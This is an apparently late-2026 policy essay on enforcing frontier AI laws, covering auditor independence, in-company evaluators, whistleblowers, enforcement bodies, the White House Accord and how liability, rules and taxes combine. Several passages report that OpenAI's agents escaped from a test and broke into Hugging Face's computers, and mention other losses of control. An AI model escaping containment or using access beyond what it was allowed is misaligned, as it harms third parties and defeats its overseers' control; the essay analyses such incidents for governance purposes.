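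The longest delay may have come before any reporting deadline began. Whatever the exact dates, at least a month passed between the access in June and when OpenAI learned of it in August. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois's from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three therefore does nothing about a company that doesn't look for incidents. A duty to log what agents do and check the logs within a set time would address that directly.

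### Auditors who depend on their clients

An audit can reveal violations that a developer has overlooked or hidden, provided the auditor is willing to report them. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested this in an experiment with polluting plants. The state required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could lose a client.

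In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants over two years, randomly assigning 233 to a reformed audit system and leaving the rest in the old one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

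Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the researchers' own measurements put the share at 59%. These auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the heaviest polluters accounting for most of the reduction.

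The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. But the combination worked. Auditing firms that operated under both systems reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement did not require replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

The American AI laws and proposals adopt only parts of it:

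| System | Who selects the auditor | Protection against a friendly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, reformed | Researchers, at random | Central payment, repeat measurements and, later, pay for accuracy |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest in each other, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | The registry does not assign auditors | Conflict-of-interest rules and possible removal from the registry |
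| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed evaluators | A federal license |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The government | Government evaluators do the testing |

The Illinois General Assembly's text bars a developer from paying its auditor more for a favorable report, but lets it hire someone else the following year. If an audit brings in $2 million a year and an agreeable auditor can expect to keep the work for ten years, an honest one risks losing $20 million. The problem may be worse than in Gujarat, because there are so few large frontier developers that an auditor who offends one can't easily find another client.

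Illinois also has no license, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors, according to an opinion column in The Korea Times (2026). The law requires demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the developer initially decides who meets that requirement.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer can then redact the report before sending it to the state. These restrictions protect secrets that attackers or competitors would want, but they make it harder for officials to check the auditor's conclusions.

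California has started by regulating AI auditors rather than the audits themselves. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a framework for organizations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law. According to a summary on CalMatters, the June version of AB 1405 bans auditors from accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. Violations could lead to removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general.

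The registry may have few frontier audits to regulate at first. The California State Assembly's analysis of the 2025 version defined a covered audit as one that another state statute requires, and SB 53 does not require any. MLex (2026) describes the new laws as a first step toward audit requirements. If California adds such a requirement, it could use the registry to assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

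Repeat measurements will be harder for AI than for factories. A technician can measure smoke from the same chimney again, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer took its framework's risk assessment seriously. The state could still repeat simpler checks, such as whether a classifier was running or how many disguised cyber requests got past it.

The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, which gave plants another reason to respond to accurate audits. In Illinois, if an audit accurately reports that a developer broke its framework, the developer faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. The same limit applies if the developer skips the audit, so skipping it could cost less than paying for a thorough one.

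More inspections don't necessarily help much either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment that the same researchers ran alongside the audit reform, in which Gujarat's regulator doubled its inspections of some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the regulator already knew where to look for the worst polluters. Officials in California and New York have no comparable knowledge of frontier developers, so random checks might teach them more.

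### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss a model that a company trains, uses internally and replaces between visits. Evaluators who work inside the company all year can see training runs and near misses as they happen. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents as repeating that commitment but ruling out a slowdown in development unless the rest of the industry slows too.

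Three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the Hugging Face attack found that the company's first explanation of the agents' behavior was wrong. They could do this because they had inside access to the agents' written reasoning. An outsider testing the finished product could not have discovered what its predecessors had done during training.

A company that invites an evaluator can also withdraw the invitation. The evaluator may come to depend on the company for access, pay or future work, much as Gujarat's auditors did. A statute could give the evaluator a fixed term and a duty to report directly to officials. Without these protections, evaluations will still help committed developers learn about their mistakes sooner, but a careless developer can keep the evaluator away from whatever it doesn't want found.

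New York is setting up a public alternative, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will help test advanced AI systems. The center will also work with the office that administers the RAISE Act to review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its independence from the companies is a clear advantage, but it can study only what they disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The center could therefore catch a false claim about how well a product refuses dangerous requests, but would probably miss an intrusion by an unreleased model.

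### Employees who come forward

Employees can reveal what a company hides from everyone else. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of these cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of public companies.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. Large developers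 must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections wouldn't cover an engineer outside the developer's safety teams who notices that a filter is switched off. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct to the government, but a dangerous practice isn't always illegal. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, even though public attention may deter a developer more than a $1 million fine.

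Protection from retaliation doesn't make reporting worthwhile for someone who fears for their career or a large shareholding. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and 30% of its largest fine would be $300,000. Payments seem to encourage reporting. In the 2010 study, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, a person who exposes false bills to the government can claim a share of the money recovered.

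In September 2026, before the RAISE Act's effective date, the New York attorney general's office issued an alert urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI companies, according to The Legal 500. The attorney general could already use what they disclose in cases under older laws.

### Who can bring a case

Each authority has its own powers, and most have had them for only a short time.

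| Authority | Main law | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | SB 53 and unfair competition law | Has sued OpenAI under broader laws; no reported SB 53 fine |
| New York attorney general's ASSET unit | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Preparing and hiring; the act is not yet enforceable |
| Illinois attorney general | SB 315, from January 2027 | Act not yet enforceable; audits begin in 2028 |
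| European Commission's AI Office | EU AI Act | Fining power since August 2026; no reported fine |
| Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act | Inquiry confirmed; no reported complaint or fine |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the only official who can seek fines under SB 53. His November suit against OpenAI relies instead on broader laws, which cover conduct that SB 53's narrow definitions may exclude. The suit is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 itself deters anyone.

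Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting developers and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The act, however, gives the Office of Emergency Services few means of verification. The office receives and reviews reports, but the act doesn't authorize it to inspect a company or demand its logs. The attorney general can use general investigative powers, but someone first has to give him a reason to investigate.

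Proving a violation may also be difficult. A false statement doesn't violate SB 53 if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In New York, a developer can argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. These provisions can protect companies from unfair penalties, but well-paid lawyers can also dispute whether each one applies, in a case worth $1 million to the state.

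New York's attorney general announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17, the day after California sued OpenAI. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will also lend technical experts to the office's other investigations. The attorney general's existing powers cover hacking and fraud, including violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the unit could help bring a case over an intrusion by an AI agent even if the RAISE Act didn't apply.

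A separate New York body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will administer the RAISE Act and has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1. The state may act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers. Illinois sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file its equivalent statement. A developer that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees.

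Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its frontier law. If the attorney general lacks staff, evidence or political interest, a violation can go unpunished. An elected attorney general may also prefer a famous defendant to a more dangerous but obscure one. According to The Legal 500, thirteen states will have new attorneys general in January, some of whom campaigned on AI safety. Enforcement may therefore change considerably even if the laws stay the same.

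The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2, 2026. A fine within four months of that date would have been unusually quick, because a developer has the right to see the case against it and respond. The office can request information without announcing it, so its early work is hard to judge from outside.

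The Federal Trade Commission has gone beyond informal questions but has not publicly accused anyone. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so that incident can't have prompted it.

The commission usually can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order, often by agreement, and can then seek fines if the company violates that order. This can take years, but the fines can be large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 privacy order. An order requiring an AI developer to keep its promised safeguards could deter later violations far better than SB 53, even if it cost the company nothing at first.

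### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal penalties for violations.

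The accord sets no penalty, so the expected fine in Becker's formula is zero however likely the government is to discover a broken promise. An external auditor could still find problems that managers want to fix, and a company that ignored the auditor could lose the trust of customers, employees or investors. Those pressures existed before the signing, though a public commitment makes a company's failure easier to notice.

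The government could still punish a company informally, for instance by using export law again, but it could do the same to a company that kept its promises.

If a signatory falsely claimed to follow the accord, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could treat the claim as deceptive, and investors could sue if it appeared in a listing document. A company that openly abandoned its external audits would avoid a charge of deception and would face no penalty under the accord.

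## Combining rules, taxes and liability

California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in because SB 53 left the state's broader laws in place. Any legislature that writes a safety rule has to decide whether victims and states can still sue a company that obeys the rule. If the legislature also taxes the company, it has to make sure the company doesn't pay twice for the same harm.

### Shavell's four tests

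In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, some of these tests favor liability and others favor regulation.

Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. Developers know more about their models and what safeguards cost. Officials may know more about attackers, since they have intelligence agencies and can collect incident reports from several developers. On balance, the comparison favors liability, unless developers are so optimistic that they misjudge the risk.

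The second test favors rules for the largest harms. A developer that could raise $50 billion could pay in full for the damage from an attack on a hospital, but for only 5% of a $1 trillion disaster. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* connects this to corporate law. States let shareholders risk no more than they invested, on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with a company's harm to others. Nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards, so the article calls for postponing AI developers' share offerings until Congress has enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops. This is a good argument for acting in advance, though a license helps only if officials can recognize a dangerous model.

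The third test depends on the type of harm. OpenAI had records linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not easily have escaped a suit. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a thief uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved. Rules have the advantage in such cases.

Shavell thought that running costs usually favored liability, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. But each lawsuit is expensive. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. If supervision cost $20 million a year for each of five developers, the total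 would be $100 million. That would be less than the overhead of lawsuits if the developers would otherwise pay more than about $200 million a year in them. Frontier AI is unusually cheap to supervise because it has so few developers, whereas inspecting every driver would take millions of visits.

### Liability at the center or at the edges

Researchers who accept most of these points still disagree about which system should come first. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gaps until the government regulates AI properly, and should support the regulations after that. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

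The argument for regulation starts with harms that lawsuits can't address, such as election interference, losses spread over many victims, and disasters that would bankrupt the developer. A regulator can order precautions against all of these. Courts also develop the law slowly, because most cases settle before a judge issues a ruling that could guide other developers.

But they see advantages in keeping lawsuits. A court can consider a new technology without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. Concern about companies influencing regulators has become more prominent since Anthropic began asking for regulation. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's proposals would protect large developers by burdening new ones.

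Three months later, Gabriel Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that damages suit AI better than a tax does. Officials can tax carbon dioxide because they can estimate what each ton contributes to climate change, even though they can't trace a flood to a particular power plant. Weil thinks AI is the opposite case because nobody can say how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds, but people can often trace an injury to a particular system. He would use insurance requirements to make developers pay before an accident, and other policies for harms that tort law can't reach.

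Both sides agree that ordinary damages can't deter the largest disasters, and both want legislation to make liability clearer. They disagree about whether courts can award damages for the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. In one version of Weil's drug trial example, 100 deceived participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds $2 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. If courts can do this reliably, liability can deal with extreme risks too; otherwise, those risks need a regulator.

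Weil responds to doubts about the 0.2% figure by arguing that regulators have to estimate the same risk before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has at least seen how the system failed. That is true, but a jury needs a more precise estimate than a regulator does. If the real risk was 0.02%, the award should have been $200 million, whereas a rule requiring a cheap safeguard would be worthwhile at either level of risk.

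Events since 2024 have supported parts of both arguments. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined an AI-written computer worm that escapes from a developer's test and damages millions of machines. OpenAI's agents did much less damage in July 2026, but they too escaped from a test, and they broke into Hugging Face's computers. Weil's approach requires a warning and an identifiable developer with enough money to pay a large award, and this case had both. But punitive damages for a near miss also require a plaintiff, and Hugging Face chose not to sue. California's suit seeks penalties and changes in OpenAI's practices, not a payment for the catastrophe the agents might have caused.

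The regulation that van der Merwe and colleagues preferred has also been slow to arrive. The three state frontier laws don't require any particular level of safety, and Congress had passed no general frontier law by early December 2026. Lawsuits are still making up for the missing regulation, but slowly, and courts have not reached a final judgment in the main AI injury cases. Events in these years have confirmed much of what van der Merwe and colleagues wrote about the limits of liability, but they also give some support to Weil's doubts about relying on regulators.

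### Why a rule and a lawsuit can work better together

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson showed in 1990 that using both regulation and liability can be better than using either alone if companies don't know what courts will consider reasonable care. Economists had tended to treat the two as substitutes.

The developer in the earlier example can buy a $100 safeguard and then $50 of monitoring for each subscription. Its competitors have also begun to use a $5 refinement to the monitoring. Courts would almost certainly call the developer careless if it left out the safeguard, but it can only guess what they would say about leaving out the monitoring or the refinement. The probabilities in the table are invented.

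| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Chance that a court finds the developer careless | Developer's cost plus expected damages | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard only | $100 | $200 | 20% | $140 | $300 |
| Safeguard and monitoring | $150 | $100 | 10% | $160 | $250 |
| Safeguard, monitoring and refinement | $155 | $30 | 5% | $156.50 | $185 |

With liability alone, the developer takes too little care because it is uncertain whether courts will require monitoring. It stops at the safeguard because stopping there costs it only $140. If courts had clearly said that reasonable care includes monitoring, the developer would face $300 in costs and damages without monitoring and $150 with it, so it would install the monitoring.

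A rule that requires monitoring fixes this. But under the rule alone, the developer leaves out the refinement to save $5, and society's cost is $250. When liability is added to the rule, the refinement lowers the developer's cost from $160 to $156.50, so the developer adds it and society's cost falls to $185.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson also found that uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care if a little extra greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. A minimum rule can't correct that. Their analysis also implies that officials should set a lower minimum when companies also face liability than when the rule is used alone. This helps with AI because officials can require safeguards they understand and rely on the threat of lawsuits to encourage newer ones.

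### What compliance buys

The two instruments work together in the example only because the developer can still lose a lawsuit after following the rule. A compliance defense can remove or reduce that risk. A full shield bars the suit, while a presumption of care lets the victim sue but makes the victim prove that following the rule was not enough. Suppose the presumption halves the developer's chance of losing.

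| What compliance buys | Expected damages without the refinement | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the developer add the $5 refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shield | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Presumption of care | $5 | $0.75 | $4.25 | No |
| No protection | $10 | $1.50 | $8.50 | Yes |

With the shield, the result is the same as under the rule alone. The presumption leaves the developer with slightly too little reason to add the refinement. A weaker presumption that cut the chance of losing by a quarter would leave it with enough.

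American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not proof. Shavell supported this approach because some companies can cheaply do more than a general rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even protecting only companies that follow the rules from liability could keep safety practices from improving while researchers are still working out what makes AI safe.

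The argument for shielding compliant developers from liability is predictability. Without a shield, a developer may follow every rule and still face a jury that sets a different standard after an accident. If juries often make mistakes, the developer may spend too much on precautions or keep a useful product off the market.

#### Ball's opt-in certification

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that developers could earn protection from some tort claims through voluntary certification. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. If one of these organizations certified a developer, nobody could sue that developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models.

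The shield would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or claims under other laws such as consumer protection. It also would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so if a model escaped from a test and broke into someone's computers, the victim could still sue. The hospital in the earlier example would probably lose its claim, because the developer's customer carried out the attack.

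Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a supplier of general intelligence should not be liable for everything its customers do with it. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another company in the chain was more careless. For open-weight models, he argues, negligence would amount to strict liability, because the developer could always have protected the model better by keeping it closed.

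The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because an AI developer already reads requests with automated filters and refuses some of them, so it can often prevent misuse at a reasonable cost. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, also mentions vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers as innovations with limited liability. But American makers of routine childhood vaccines need approval before they sell, and a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for a compensation fund. Ball's proposal would take away the hospital's claim without providing such a fund.

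His scheme can still improve on liability alone. If certification required the $50 monitoring, a developer that joined would reduce society's cost from $300 to $250. But the developer in the example would not join, because the shield would save it only the $40 it expects to pay in damages, which is less than the monitoring costs. Weak liability would therefore reduce the incentive to seek certification, since developers would join only if they feared lawsuits enough.

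Competition among the private organizations could also lead them to lower their standards. Ball's remedy is that if the commission revoked an organization's license, every developer certified by that organization would lose its protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid a lax organization, but it could also make the commission reluctant to revoke a license, especially if one organization had certified most of the industry.

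He also suggests softer versions. The shield could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, developers could get a presumption of care or no protection. A presumption could also replace the shield entirely, though some developers might then not join.

#### California's SB 813

California considered Ball's idea in SB 813. The bill's first version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A revised version replaced immunity with a presumption of reasonable care, according to BillTrack50, and stalled in committee in May 2025.

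Neither protection had survived by the summer of 2026, when the bill summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) omitted the liability provisions. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow when he published his proposal. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

The governor signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides that in a suit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the jury can still find the developer careless. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

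The law takes effect in January 2027, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors. A developer may want an audit to reassure customers or to have evidence for a future trial. But a careless developer has little reason to get one, since no law requires it and it brings no immunity.

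#### Amodei's position

On November 30 Dario Amodei rejected any compliance defense, which would protect companies from lawsuits if they followed the regulations. He wants regulation in addition to existing liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes the passage. Amodei's position carries some weight because it goes against his company's financial interest.

Amodei's position is still milder than Weil's. He would hold a company responsible for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and would divide responsibility according to fault. Dividing it this way could greatly reduce what victims recover in misuse cases. If a jury assigned 90% of the fault to the unknown attacker and 10% to the developer, and the developer owed only its own share, the hospital would recover $200,000 of its $2 million. Some states, at least in certain cases, make one defendant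 pay the whole amount if the others can't. The hospital would need a rule like that to recover the rest.

### Federal override of state law

A federal law can also take away a victim's claim by overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws without setting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

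The 2026 drafts offer federal rules in return, but differ on how much state law to displace. The July text of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft would override some state rules, while the revised FRONTIER Act and the two newer bills would leave stronger state rules in place. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum standard, which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of his company's draft.

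Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute article *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, makes the familiar argument that a single federal framework should replace the patchwork of state rules. That argument is fairly weak while the three state frontier laws share most of their text, and replacing them with a weaker federal law would also end Illinois's yearly audit requirement.

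Congress can override state regulations without overriding state tort law, but a carelessly drafted law can do both. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring different state "requirements" for medical devices also barred most suits claiming that a device with full federal approval should have been safer. A year later, under a drug law with no similar clause, it allowed a patient to sue over a warning label that federal officials had approved. If Congress combined approval of AI models with a ban on additional state requirements, it could give developers close to full protection from tort suits without ever debating it. A clause that expressly preserves tort suits would prevent this.

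Weil argues that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem because it doesn't tell companies what to do, so a developer has the same reason to prevent harm in every state. The argument is mostly right about precautions, but developers would still face different state rules on damages and on crimes by customers. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal liability law, provided that Congress doesn't abolish the state rules without replacing them.

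### When a tax and damages overlap

A developer that pays a corrective tax for expected harm and then pays damages when the harm occurs pays twice for the same harm. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible customers, the right price with the $100 safeguard was $900, which covered $700 in costs and $200 for the remaining harm. If the developer owed both a $200 tax and $200 in expected damages, the price would rise to $1,100 and sales would fall from 600 to 400.

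In this example, charging the developer twice would reduce society's net benefit from $180,000 to $160,000. Net benefit is also $160,000 under negligence, where nobody charges the developer for the remaining $200.

The government can avoid the overlap by subtracting damages from the tax. A developer that had paid $150 in damages per sale would owe only the remaining $50. A tax meant to pay for public services, such as Casar's, doesn't create this overlap because it isn't a charge for the harm. Fines are also different, because they need to be higher than the harm when officials catch only some violations.

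### Three harms compared

These choices matter more for some harms than for others.

| Harm | Liability | Rules | Corrective tax | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to shut down a power grid | Covers only what the developer can pay | Can require safeguards before sale | Needs an estimate of a very rare event | A gap |
| A developer's agent breaks into another company | Works well if the victim sues | Can require logs, secure tests and prompt reports | Misses harm that happens before any sale | Several penalties for one intrusion, or no suit at all |
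| AI makes millions of small frauds slightly more successful | Rarely works | Can require basic filters | Can charge sellers for the total | A gap now, and double payment if states also win settlements |

Suppose the attack on the grid would cause $1 trillion in harm, as in the earlier example, and has a 0.1% chance of happening this year. The expected harm is then $1 billion. A developer that can pay only $50 billion expects to lose at most $50 million through liability, which leaves $950 million of the expected harm uncharged. A rule could require the $100 million precaution directly. If a tax already charged for the full expected harm, adding liability would overcharge the developer by at most 5%, so lawmakers needn't worry much about charging twice.

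Two reasonable-sounding laws could together create a worrying gap. The state definitions of catastrophic risk may leave out a cyberattack that criminals direct themselves. If a legislature also gave certified developers a full shield against misuse claims, a developer might have neither a duty to plan for such an attack nor liability for it. Ball's version of the shield, which has a size limit, would still allow claims over a disaster this large, but the developer might be unable to pay them.

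Liability is best suited to the intrusion by an agent, because investigators can identify the developer from its records and the loss is small enough for the developer to pay. Even Ball would let the victim sue. But some legal wrongs require intent, which a court may not want to attribute to software. Under the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, a court would presume that an AI system had whatever intent it would infer from the same conduct by a human.

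If the intrusion cost the victim $5 million and ten states each added a $5 million penalty, the developer would pay $55 million. That total, eleven times the harm, would be right if only one intrusion in eleven came to light. California says OpenAI publicly reported roughly a third of its losses of control. If the same share of intrusions came to light, the right total would be about $15 million. States could agree to let one of them lead the case and share the penalty. They also need a way to act when the victim, like Hugging Face, decides not to sue.

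If AI makes fraud slightly more effective and ten million people each lose $50 as a result, the current risk is that nobody pays for the harm. The victims can't trace their losses to a developer, and state frontier AI laws don't count such losses as catastrophic. Requiring developers to use a filter could prevent some of the fraud, and charging them based on total losses could give them a reason to prevent more.

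If the charge collected $500 million and state attorneys general then won another $500 million for the same losses, the sellers would pay twice. Congress could prevent this by deducting one payment from the other. It would also have to decide how to spend the money. Processing ten million claims at $10 each would take $100 million, a fifth of the $500 million, so paying banks to block fraudulent transfers might do more good than sending each victim a check.
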